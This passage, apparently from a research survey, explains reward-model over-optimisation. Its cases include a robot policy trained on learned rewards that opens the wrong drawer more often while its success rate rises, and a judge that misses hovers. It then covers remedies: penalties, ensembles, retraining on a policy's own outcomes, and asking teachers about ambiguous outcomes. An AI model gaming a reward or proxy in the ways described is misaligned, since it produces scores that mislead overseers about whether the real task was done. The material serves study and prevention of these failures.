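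Optimising against an inaccurate reward model isn't always harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount. It still ranks the responses correctly, so optimising against it does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favour some of the policy's possible responses over others.

### Opening the wrong drawer

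Engineers can see a test score fall and know to stop, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found a failure that became more common while the policy's success rate also rose. In their simulation, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, with the upper drawer already partly open. They counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The simulator recorded what happened, while the reward model received only camera images and the instruction.

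The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues trained copies of it against the reward models Robometer and RoboReward. As a control, they trained other copies on the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
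|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The control's 1.6-point increase is within the margin of error. Since the task, starting policy and training method were the same, the learned rewards must have caused the extra wrong-object failures.

The usual test of a reward model didn't reveal the problem. This test measures how often the model scores a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scored 0.850. When only wrong-object failures counted as failures, it scored 0.539. The overall figure was much higher because only 72 of the 424 failures were of this kind, and Robometer scored 0.914 against the others:

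$$\tfrac{72}{424}\times 0.539+\tfrac{352}{424}\times 0.914 = 0.850$$

Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts. By the reweighting formula, training should therefore make both successes and these failures more common. Robometer's scores seem to depend on whether the robot is opening a drawer, but not on which drawer it opens. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "open the top drawer", Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle drawer, but all the scores fell almost to zero when they changed it to "pick up the cup".

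Further tests of the policies on a real robot arm used 120 trials for each reward. The starting policy had wrong-object failures in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained on true completion in 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion. Judged only by success rate, both rewards would have seemed to work.

Accuracy on withheld examples is still worth measuring. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it. They compared the original model with versions saved at different stages of training, so the differences in accuracy were probably large. They also judged the policies by success, a measure that would have missed the problem with the drawers.

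### Predicting the failure before training

The reweighting formula needs only the starting policy's outcomes and their rewards, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check to run before training. Engineers run the starting policy a few hundred times, label what happened and score each attempt with the reward model. They then compare the average score of attempts with a particular failure to the average score of the attempts that failure could replace. If the attempts with the failure score higher, training should make the failure more common.

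Luo and colleagues tested this on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while ignoring another cube. The starting policy mostly picked a cube by its position, so wrong-object stacks replaced correct ones. Robometer also gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube the robot used. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase only if a nearly red cube stood in the favoured position. These stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two tested, where success reached 88% and 84%.

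The check gave the right answer in all nine studies, including seven where the prediction came before training. It needed between 120 and 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run. It is better at predicting the direction of a change than its size, because training also creates behaviour that the starting policy never showed. For the drawer task, given how much the reward had risen, the formula implied an increase of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The average increase over eight runs was 10.2 points.

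The formula also applies when success falls. In a simpler set-up, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences that the policy turned into movements. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

Luo and colleagues used the simulator again to repair the reward. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting place, rendered new images and had Robometer score those. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now looked as if the robot had achieved nothing. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, much like training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, training this way eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the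 real arm, the resulting policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials.

Re-rendering the images without moving anything back made no such difference. Withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved also failed on the drawer task, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

The repair needs no labels, but it requires a simulator and an instruction that names the relevant objects, which "tidy the room" does not. The check requires someone to have already thought of opening the wrong drawer as a separate kind of failure. An engineer who grouped all the failures together would have seen only the 0.850.

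### Perceived and true success

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) shows reward hacking after training by plotting each task as a point, with perceived success on the horizontal axis and true success on the vertical axis. Perceived success is the reward model's highest progress estimate during each attempt, averaged over attempts. A task at the lower right has high perceived success but low true success, so the policy has exploited the reward model. A task at the lower left is low on both, which usually means the reward was too weak or noisy for the robot to learn from.

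The robots started with random movements and had to learn 40 tasks from the reward model alone. When GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, supplied the reward, the failed tasks were mostly at the lower right. Schroeder and colleagues' model, SOLE-R1, describes what has changed in the video before it estimates progress, and its failed tasks were mostly at the lower left. Robots trained with SOLE-R1 reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5. In a manual review of 100 attempts, false detections of success accounted for 42% of GPT-5's errors and 9% of SOLE-R1's. SOLE-R1 more often missed brief events, such as the moment of contact.

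SOLE-R1's training data included simulated robots making random mistakes. Reward hacking increased substantially when Schroeder and colleagues left these out and trained only on expert videos, some of which were partly reversed. The model then tended to give credit when the gripper was merely near a handle.

The policy that opened the wrong drawer would look fairly good on such a plot, because both its perceived and true success rose. The plots show when a policy has learned to exploit the reward model's errors instead of doing the task, but not when it has learned to do both.

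### Harder failures without exploitation

A judge can also miss a larger share of a policy's failures after the policy is trained, even if the training never used the judge's verdicts. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, simulated a robot arm that had to place a cube in a tray. After each round of 100 attempts, they refitted the policy to the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. A vision-language model also judged the final image of each attempt, but its verdicts were recorded and not used in training. One common failure was a hover, in which the arm was still holding the cube above the floor of the tray.

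| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the judge accepted as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers, as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The policy couldn't have learned to exploit the judge, because the judge's verdicts had no effect on training. The judge was the same model throughout, but the hovers it had to judge changed. The camera was low and in front of the tray, so the rim could hide the gap under a cube held just above the tray's floor. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

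Training raised the share of hovers below the rim from 31.3% to 52.6%. The judge accepted 86% of these low hovers without training and 90% with it. It accepted about 5% of the higher ones in both cases. The judge's reliability at each height barely changed, but more of the remaining failures were below the rim, where it was unreliable. Guan and colleagues call this coverage shift.

Guan and colleagues suggest a plausible reason why the hovers became lower. The policy used the same height settings for the cube whether or not the arm let go. Successful attempts tended to release the cube low, so refitting to them lowered the arm even on the rare attempts when it failed to let go. A control supports part of this explanation. Refitting the policy to all its attempts, good and bad, left success at 66.7% but raised the judge's acceptance of hovers to 41.4%. More than half of the original increase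 in acceptance therefore came from the refitting procedure, not from selecting successes. The study established the effect for one judge, one task and one camera, using a simple scripted controller, and a neural network might not link the release and hover heights in the same way.

The last two rows of the table measure different things. An engineer who had measured the judge before training would expect it to miss 31% of hovers, when in fact it would miss half. But undetected hovers per attempt fell by more than four fifths, so the trained robot was still much safer, at least with respect to hovers.

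In other experiments, the judge did select the training attempts, and the robot's behaviour depended on which attempts the judge got wrong. With one judge, the trained robot left the cube behind the tray in 15.4% of attempts. Guan and colleagues then shuffled the judge's verdicts among the successes and, separately, among the failures, so that just as many bad attempts were accepted, but at random. The robot trained on the shuffled verdicts left the cube behind the tray in only 1.2% of attempts. Shuffling clearly reduced the failure being tracked in four of the eight settings tested, which fits the general point that systematic errors do more damage than random ones.

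### Staying close to the starting policy

Engineers can keep a strong penalty for moving away from the starting policy, or stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

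The drawer experiments showed the same pattern. Luo and colleagues started with a policy that already had some training against reward models, and measured the changes every 10 rounds. After 10 rounds, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7 points. After 40 rounds, success had risen by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. Stopping early would have prevented some of the harm but lost most of the benefit.

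The penalty is more useful against strange outcomes that the starting policy almost never produces. The formula multiplies each outcome's original frequency, so an outcome that never occurred at the start stays at zero. A policy that started with no chance of making Soares's tiny smiling figures would therefore never make them, but an agent that searched over all possible plans without a penalty could.

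This protection weakens quickly as $\beta$ falls. Suppose a bad outcome occurs once in a million attempts and the value model rates it 0.5 above everything else. At $\beta$ = 0.25, it becomes about seven times as common, which is still negligible. At $\beta$ = 0.025, its weight grows by a factor of 485 million, and it makes up more than 99% of attempts.

### Combining several value models

If value models make different mistakes, averaging their ratings should make each mistake harder to exploit. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this by pretraining five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuning each one five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But when used to pick the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining chose different responses more than half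 the time. Training a policy against one of them increased the disagreement.

Averaging or otherwise combining five reward models worked better than using a single one, especially when the five had different pretraining. But all five shared some errors. Whichever combination supplied the reward, chatbots optimised for helpfulness overused formulaic answers, and summaries optimised for accuracy became too short. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that combining models worked well with the closeness penalty, since the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

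Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic behind this limit. If $J$ models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging five models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging five models cuts it only to 0.68 of a single model's, and averaging 100 cuts it to 0.604, which is still higher than the 0.5 from averaging two models with independent errors.

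Afrin and Shihab prove that comparing models for disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share. If five models all overrate a response by 0.3, their scores are the same as if the response really were 0.3 better. To catch such errors, engineers need outside evidence of quality, such as a human label or an exact test of the result.

They also prove a limit on how far the average can overrate the selected response, apart from any constant offset. For errors without extreme outliers, the limit grows with $\sqrt{\log K}$, where $K$ is the number of responses searched. Searching 10,000 responses instead of 10 therefore only doubles the limit. This is reassuring if the shared error is small, but engineers can't determine the size of that error from the theorem.

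*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble approaches the best achievable result as it grows, provided its members share no bias. Engineers often fine-tune all the members from one base model, which makes shared errors likely. Robometer and RoboReward both rewarded opening the wrong drawer, so averaging their rewards probably wouldn't have prevented this error.

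### Retraining on the agent's own outcomes

A value model becomes unreliable partly because the policy moves to outcomes unlike the labelled ones. Engineers can therefore label the outcomes the policy now produces, retrain the value model and continue training the policy. VICE also updates the value model as the policy changes, but without new labels.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this process in small language models, again with a larger reward model in place of human labellers. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the larger model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round. Most versions improved little after the third round, and all of them still showed some over-optimisation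 after the fourth.

Training each new reward model on the labels from every round worked much better than training it on a fixed-size sample of them. Restarting from the original policy each time was reliable, while policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from what they had learned by exploiting an earlier reward model.

The drawer task offers more direct evidence for labelling a policy's own outcomes. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 simulator-labelled attempts. Three quarters of these came from policies at various stages of development, including some that had been optimising a learned reward. The classifier gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall average of 0.12. Policies trained on it improved their success rate by 15.8 points, with no increase in wrong-object failures. The classifier worked for only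 one task, whereas Robometer is meant to work for many.

Of the three remedies, only retraining adds information about the outcomes that the policy has started to produce. The closeness penalty limits how far the policy can exploit an error, and an ensemble removes errors that its members don't share. But retraining needs new labels, which cost money, each time the policy changes. A teacher with time to label only a few outcomes would do well to start with those that the value model rates highest, since the policy is moving towards them.

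## Asking the teacher about unclear outcomes

Labelling the outcomes that a value model rates highest helps catch its mistakes once a policy has begun to exploit them. An agent could avoid some of these mistakes earlier by noticing when its labels don't settle how to value an outcome and asking the teacher. Soares calls this ambiguity identification. If every tidy room in the owner's photographs has the lights on, the robot should notice that it has no label for a tidy, dark room and ask the owner before acting on a guess.

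A classifier's output doesn't show where these gaps are. If it gives a room 0.5, the owner may like half of all such rooms, or she may never have labelled anything similar. Neural networks are also notoriously overconfident, as Taylor and colleagues point out, so the output may be near 0 or 1 even when none of her labels are relevant.

Asking about every room rated near 0.5 can make things worse. Suppose the owner photographed mess only in the dark, and the robot learned the rule "the lights are on". It will then be least sure about dimly lit rooms. If it shows her untidy rooms at dusk, she will correctly call them bad, and the robot will refine its wrong rule by concluding that a good room has to be brighter.

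### Which gaps matter

An agent that looks for gaps will find far too many. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation differences. By the time it asks whether brains are necessary, the programmers have long since lost interest. People find it obvious that whether a happy-looking figure has a brain matters more than whether it is on a mountain, but the system may not.

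The agent can rank questions by their value of information, which is how much the answer should improve its decisions on average. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the teacher cares about the wind, and that if she does, ignoring it would make the outcome worse by 10. Asking about the wind is then worth at most 0.01, which is less than the value of a minute of her time. If there is an even chance that she cares about brains, and ignoring them would then make the outcome worse by 1,000, asking about them is worth up to 500.

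A good ranking requires probabilities that reflect what people tend to care about. Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from few examples. He adds that a system with a detailed model of humans may already have the data to work out that brains matter more than breezes, though it would still have to be designed to use those data correctly. A current language model could probably put these two questions in the right order, since people have written a great deal about minds and very little about whether breezes matter morally.

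### Answering only when the rules agree

Ordinary active learning, in which a learner chooses examples for a person to label, usually assumes that later cases will come from the same source as the ones it can ask about. Taylor and colleagues think this is far too strong for an agent whose own behaviour affects what it encounters. They also reject conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set includes the right one, say, 95% of the time. That isn't enough if a single error could be disastrous.

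*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a stricter standard, called KWIK learning. The learner starts with a set $H$ of candidate rules. An opponent picks the true rule from $H$ and then presents cases one at a time, in the order that is hardest for the learner. For each case, the learner either gives an answer or outputs ⊥, meaning "I don't know", and then sees the label. If any answer is not within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the whole run fails. The chance of failure must be at most $\delta$, and there must be a limit on how often the learner outputs ⊥.

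If $H$ is finite and the labels contain no errors, the learner can keep every rule that fits the labels so far. When all the surviving rules agree about a new case, it gives their answer, and otherwise it asks the teacher. Each label it asks for contradicts at least one surviving rule, so it asks at most $|H|-1$ questions before a single rule is left, or seven questions if there are eight candidate rules.

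For example, suppose the robot knows that a good room must be tidy, and that the owner may also require the lights on, the curtains open or the door shut. Each of these three conditions may or may not matter, which gives eight rules. In the worst case she requires all three, and the robot meets tidy rooms in this order:

| Conditions the room meets | Only surviving rule that calls it good | Her label | Rules left |
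|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tidy | bad | 7 |
| Lights | Tidy, lights | bad | 6 |
| Curtains | Tidy, curtains | bad | 5 |
| Door | Tidy, door | bad | 4 |
| Lights, curtains | Tidy, lights, curtains | bad | 3 |
| Lights, door | Tidy, lights, door | bad | 2 |
| Curtains, door | Tidy, curtains, door | bad | 1 |

If she cared only about tidiness, she would call the first room good, and that one label would eliminate the other seven rules. A robot that could choose its own questions would need at most three. It would ask about a room that fails only the lights condition, then one that fails only the curtains condition, then one that fails only the door condition.

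As the number of possible rules grows, the robot may have to ask far more questions to guarantee that it is never wrong. With 20 possible conditions there are 1,048,576 rules, and an unlucky robot could ask 1,048,575 questions. Nearly all of these questions are needed only because the robot must never be wrong. Li and colleagues point out that a learner allowed to guess "bad" when unsure, and told whenever it is wrong, would make at most 21 mistakes on a problem of this kind.

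The learner also needs more labels when they are noisy. To estimate the probability that the teacher would call one kind of outcome good to within $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$, it needs about $\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ labels for that kind of outcome. An estimate within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes 185 labels.

Knowing something about the form of the rule can greatly reduce the number of questions a learner needs to ask. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a bar has one regular who always starts fights and another who always prevents them. Ten regulars can form 1,024 different groups, but there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner can learn to predict fights after at most 89 questions.

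### When no candidate rule is true

The method can fail badly if the true rule isn't among the candidates. Suppose the owner cares about tidiness and also objects to the cat being shut in the wardrobe, but none of the robot's eight rules mentions the cat. If the robot sees a tidy room that meets all three conditions but has the cat in the wardrobe, the room is good under all eight rules, so the robot doesn't ask about it.

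The teacher's answers can also mislead the robot. Suppose the first unclear room meets none of the three conditions, and the cat is in the wardrobe. She calls the room bad because of the cat, and the robot discards the rule "tidy", which was the closest to the truth. The next room is tidy, with only the lights on and no cat, and she calls it good. The only surviving rule is now "tidy, lights". The robot will never ask another question, and it will reject every tidy, dark room with complete confidence.

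Sometimes the labels contradict every rule, which at least shows the learner that its list was incomplete. Li and colleagues left the general case as an open problem. Taylor and colleagues report that a 2011 extension handles some forms of it, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even when the rules are simple weighted sums. When Taylor and colleagues wrote, there were no known efficient KWIK methods for rules as complex as a neural network.

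Jessica Taylor described a Bayesian approach to this problem in a 2016 talk, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The learner starts with a probability $Q(f)$ for each rule $f$. These probabilities are wrong in some way, and an unknown distribution $P$ is right. Taylor assumes only that $Q$ contains a "grain of truth":

$$Q(f)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{k}\,P(f)\quad\text{for every rule } f$$

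If $k$ is 100, the learner can underestimate a rule's probability by at most a factor of 100. Summing over rules gives the same limit for the probability that a plan is catastrophic. If the learner calculates, using $Q$, that this probability is one in a million, the true probability is at most one in 10,000. A cautious agent could therefore ask the teacher whenever $k$ times its estimate of the danger is too high.

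Taylor reported early results suggesting that, in at least some settings, a learner could avoid catastrophes and do nearly as well as if it had known $P$. The assumption is weaker than KWIK's, because the learner can be badly wrong about how likely each rule is. But every rule that has nonzero probability under $P$ must also have nonzero probability under $Q$. If $Q$ gives zero probability to every rule about cats and $P$ does not, no finite $k$ satisfies the inequality.

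### Asking about imagined outcomes

A KWIK learner has to wait for an unclear case to come up. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization (ReQueST), a method that lets the agent make up cases to ask about.

The agent first uses records of past behaviour to train a generative model. This estimates which starting states are likely and how each action changes the state, so it can invent a sequence of events, $\tau$, and estimate its probability $p(\tau)$. The agent shows invented sequences to the teacher, who labels each step good, unsafe or neutral. Four neural networks learn to predict her labels, and the agent computes the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ as

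$$\hat R(s,a,s')=\sum_{c\,\in\,\{\text{good, unsafe, neutral}\}} p(c\mid s,a,s')\,R_c$$

where $p$ is the average of the four networks' predictions and $R_c$ is a fixed reward for each class. In one task, a good step earned 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step with an 85% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe therefore scores 0.85 − 1 = −0.15, and the agent would rather do nothing.

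Calculating the full value of information for each possible question would take too long, so ReQueST uses four substitutes. In each round it invents one sequence of each kind:

- One on which the four networks disagree most, because a label there is likely to change their predictions.
- One with the highest predicted reward, to expose false positives before the agent acts on them.
- One with the lowest predicted reward, to check what the model considers unsafe and to collect more examples of it.
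- One as different as possible from everything labelled so far. This is most useful early on, when all four networks may be wrong in the same way.

Each search maximises $J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$, where $J$ measures one of these four properties and $\lambda$ controls how realistic the sequence must be. Without such a control, a learner may ask people "weird" questions instead of informative ones. The online essay *Reliable prediction* also discusses this known problem. But too much realism rules out the unfamiliar outcomes that most need a label. Reddy and colleagues found that the best setting depended on the task. A simple navigation task needed $\lambda=0$, while in a car-racing game the method worked best when every sequence obeyed the learned model of the game.

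In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. It started in the lower left corner during training, far from the trap in the upper right, but started in the upper right during the test. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two agents that could ask only about places they had visited in training. These two rarely came near the trap in training, did not learn to recognise any of the unsafe states, and ended up in the trap in 75% of tests. ReQueST learned to recognise all of the unsafe states without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap.

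The questions also corrected a false positive. The first examples led up and to the right towards the goal, so the reward model predicted even higher rewards further in that direction. The highest-rated examples that ReQueST invented were therefore in the far corner. After the simulated teacher labelled them neutral, later ones were at the goal.

Reddy and colleagues designed this task as a sanity check that the other agents were bound to fail. An agent that asked about random positions across the map also learned, but more slowly, so most of ReQueST's advantage came from asking about places it had never been. When testing started from the same place as training, ReQueST did no better than the other two agents, and sometimes worse. The teacher was also a program that always gave the right label, even for strange invented states.

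### A test with human teachers

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the experiment with human teachers. The agent saw a three-dimensional arena through a camera and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total steering it safely, and the researchers used recordings of this to train a model that could generate video of what would happen next. The teaching took only 10 hours. A contractor watched short generated clips and drew a curve for each, rating how good each moment was from −1 to 1.

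The first 500 curves were for random clips. For the next 200, the system generated clips that it rated either very high or very low. The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned to avoid it. Depending on the size of the arena, ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all caused by contractors' steering mistakes.

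The original three labels (good, unsafe and neutral) worked poorly here, and an agent trained on them ate barely one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost no examples labelled good to learn from. The curves rewarded getting closer to an apple, which happened in many more clips. However, the agent could have collected the most reward by standing beside an apple forever, so Rahtz and colleagues had to add a hand-written bonus for eating it.

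They list two conditions that a real task might not meet. First, there must be nearly unsafe states, so that people can show the agent where danger begins without causing harm. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor has no such state, because the cup is safe until the robot lets go. Second, people must be able to recognise danger, and a teacher who sees only part of an outcome may not.

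### Asking about likely successes

Singh and colleagues used a simpler rule on their real robot arm. At fixed intervals, the robot looked back over the states it had visited since its last question and asked about the one its classifier rated most likely to be a success. They also tried the usual rule of asking about the most uncertain state, but it didn't work very well.

For example, suppose the classifier gives 0.95 to a mug lying half on the coaster, 0.5 to a mug beside it and 0.02 to a mug across the table. The usual rule would select the mug beside the coaster for the teacher to label. That label would improve the classifier's general accuracy, but the policy is being trained to reach the state rated 0.95, which is a false positive. Only a state with a high rating can be a false positive, so asking the teacher about the highest-rated states finds the errors that the policy would otherwise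 learn to exploit.

The robot asked 25 questions while learning to push the mug, 50 while learning to drape the cloth and 75 while learning to shelve the book. It asked about fewer than one in 200 of the states it visited. With these questions alone, it succeeded in 60% of mug trials, 100% of cloth trials and none of the book trials. With the questions and VICE combined, it succeeded in 100% of trials on all three tasks.

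In the combined version, the questions serve only to find new examples of success, which VICE has no other way to obtain. The robot discards the answer "bad" because VICE already counts every visited state as bad. The new examples are probably why the combination did so much better than either part.

Asking only about likely successes leaves two gaps. If the classifier wrongly rates tidy, dark rooms as bad, the robot will avoid them and never ask about them. The robot also asks only about states it has already reached, which is too late if the state is a flooded kitchen. ReQueST's invented sequences can cover both gaps if its generative model can produce these states.

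### Training classifiers to disagree

A learner can find disagreement among its classifiers only if they have learned different rules. Networks trained separately on the same labels often learn the same easy rule, so they agree even where they are all wrong. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore train classifiers to disagree. Their method, DivDis, gives one network several outputs, called heads. It trains every head to fit the labelled examples and to differ from the other heads in its predictions on a second, unlabelled set.

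Pushing the heads to give opposite answers wouldn't be enough, because a head that always says the reverse of "tidy" still looks only at tidiness. DivDis instead minimises the mutual information between the heads' predictions, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

$$I=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is how often the first head predicts $a$ while the second predicts $b$. Suppose the owner labelled only tidy, lit rooms and untidy, dark ones, and the unlabelled photographs contain all four combinations equally often. If both heads follow tidiness, $I$ is 0.69, and it stays 0.69 if one of them reverses its answers on the unlabelled photographs. If one head follows tidiness and the other follows the lights, $I$ is 0, though both still fit every label. The robot then asks the owner about the rooms where the heads disagree most, such as a tidy, dark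 one, and keeps the head whose predictions match the owner's answers.

Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds in which every labelled waterbird had water behind it and every labelled landbird had land behind it. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. An ordinary pair of networks scored 34.8%, and asking the same kind of questions to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis scored 82.4%. DivDis used 4 labels from the new setting and beat two other methods that used 128.

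DivDis did less well on a set of face photographs where the misleading feature matched most of the labels but not all. When the researchers could tune each method for the worst-performing group, DivDis scored 55.0% on that group and the best alternative scored 81.1%. That alternative needs some labelled examples that break the pattern, and none of the labelled bird pictures did.

DivDis makes some progress on the wind and elevation problem, because it trains each head to fit the labels and so tends to find features that could explain them. But it needs unlabelled examples in which one feature appears without the other. The robot's own camera would supply dark, tidy rooms within a few days. Nobody has photographs of Soares's tiny smiling figures, so an agent would have to generate such examples itself, as ReQueST does.

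### Two ideas of the coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied a similar idea to the game in which an agent learns to run right instead of collecting the coin. They call it concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept learned in one setting to another where its usual features no longer occur together. Their agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then explored, without reward, 50 levels with the coin elsewhere. Their algorithm compared images from the two sets of levels and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

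The agent could then show a person a typical high-scoring image for each of the two rewards, and the person's choice decided which reward the agent used. A "prudent" version asked nobody and maximised the average of the two.

| Agent | Reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Maximises the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| Uses the reward a person chose | 71.7% |

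One answer from a person improved the result by about six points over the prudent version. The prudent version's gain is also useful, since an agent can't always wait for a reply. However, the agent that used the chosen reward also practised on the new kind of level for 100,000 steps, and the standard agent didn't. A fairer comparison would have let the standard agent practise there too, using the old reward. The agent with the chosen reward still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it would find the two ideas in a less tidy problem.

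### Choosing comparisons for chatbots

Most recent work on choosing questions concerns reward models for chatbots, where a person answers each question by comparing two responses. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the general method, in which an algorithm scores every available comparison by how much its label should improve the reward model, then requests a label for the one with the highest score. Engineers can also choose whom to ask, which matters when teachers differ. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a limit on the number of labels needed that depends on how hard the particular problem is. Most earlier guarantees covered only the worst case.

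These methods need a good estimate of what the reward model doesn't know. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) gives each response a range of plausible scores instead of one. If response A could score anywhere from 2 to 4 and response B from 1 to 3, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the chance that a person prefers A between 27% and 95%. If the ranges were 2.9 to 3.1 and 1.9 to 2.1, that chance would be between 69% and 77%, and a label would teach the model much less.

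*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a method that updates such an estimate after every answer. On standard control benchmarks, the method needed fewer comparisons than other Bayesian methods, and its uncertainty estimates were more accurate. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating uncertainty, suggests that most earlier projects would have done better to start from a model already tuned to judge responses.

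Carefully selecting pairs may not help much when the model is already good. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares selected pairs with random ones on equal budgets, using modern language models, and reports that it is hard to do better than random selection. One likely reason is that a modern chatbot's own responses already form a rich and relevant pool, so a random pair from it is a fairly good question. This result doesn't count against ambiguity identification in Soares's sense, which concerns outcomes that the pool doesn't contain.

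The teacher's time is less of a constraint if another model can answer. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a system that relies on a low-compute reward model when that model's uncertainty is low, and sends the remaining pairs to a stronger language model. The system trains the chatbot directly on the stronger model's judgments. But the stronger model can't correct the reward model's confident mistakes, because it never receives those pairs. For example, the reward model might confidently prefer whichever response contains an apology.

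## When the agent's model of the world changes

A teacher labels outcomes as one world model represents them. If the agent later adopts a different model, its classifier may no longer find what the labels referred to. This can happen even if the agent asked about every unclear outcome and the teacher always answered correctly. An ontology is the set of basic kinds of thing a world model is built from, such as atoms, objects or people. Researchers call the problem of finding what the labels refer to in a new ontology "ontology identification".

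### The diamond maker

Soares illustrates the problem with a goal much simpler than human values. Some programmers want a system to produce diamond. Their physics describes matter only down to atoms, so they label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms that are bonded to four other carbon atoms. The classifier must be able to find atoms to use these labels, so the programmers look at how the system's world model represents atoms and write a tool that identifies them.

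The system then learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but does not have atoms as basic objects. The tool finds no carbon, so the system rates every outcome in the new model at zero, however much diamond the outcome contains.

The system still has a reason to act, because it isn't completely certain of the new physics. Its expected rating for an action $a$ is

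$$P(\text{new})\times 0 + P(\text{old})\times D_{\text{old}}(a)$$

where $D_{\text{old}}(a)$ is how much diamond the action would produce if the old physics were true after all. Suppose the system gives the old physics a probability of one in a billion. Plan A would make 1,000 tonnes of diamond under the new physics and 10 tonnes under the old. Plan B would make none under the new physics and 11 tonnes under the old. The system chooses plan B, and would do so however small the probability was, as long as it wasn't zero.

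Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page from an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky started, describes an agent that can only consider worlds made of classical atoms. Its simplest explanation for quantum experiments is a giant computer, made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside the simulation, but it isn't obvious how it would do this.

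Modern programmers could define carbon as a nucleus with six protons, but that definition might fail in turn if physicists found something more basic. According to Arbital, an agent will probably also find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics. A household robot might similarly replace its list of objects with a detailed map of surfaces. A classifier that counted the items marked "sock" on the floor would then find none and rate every floor as tidy.

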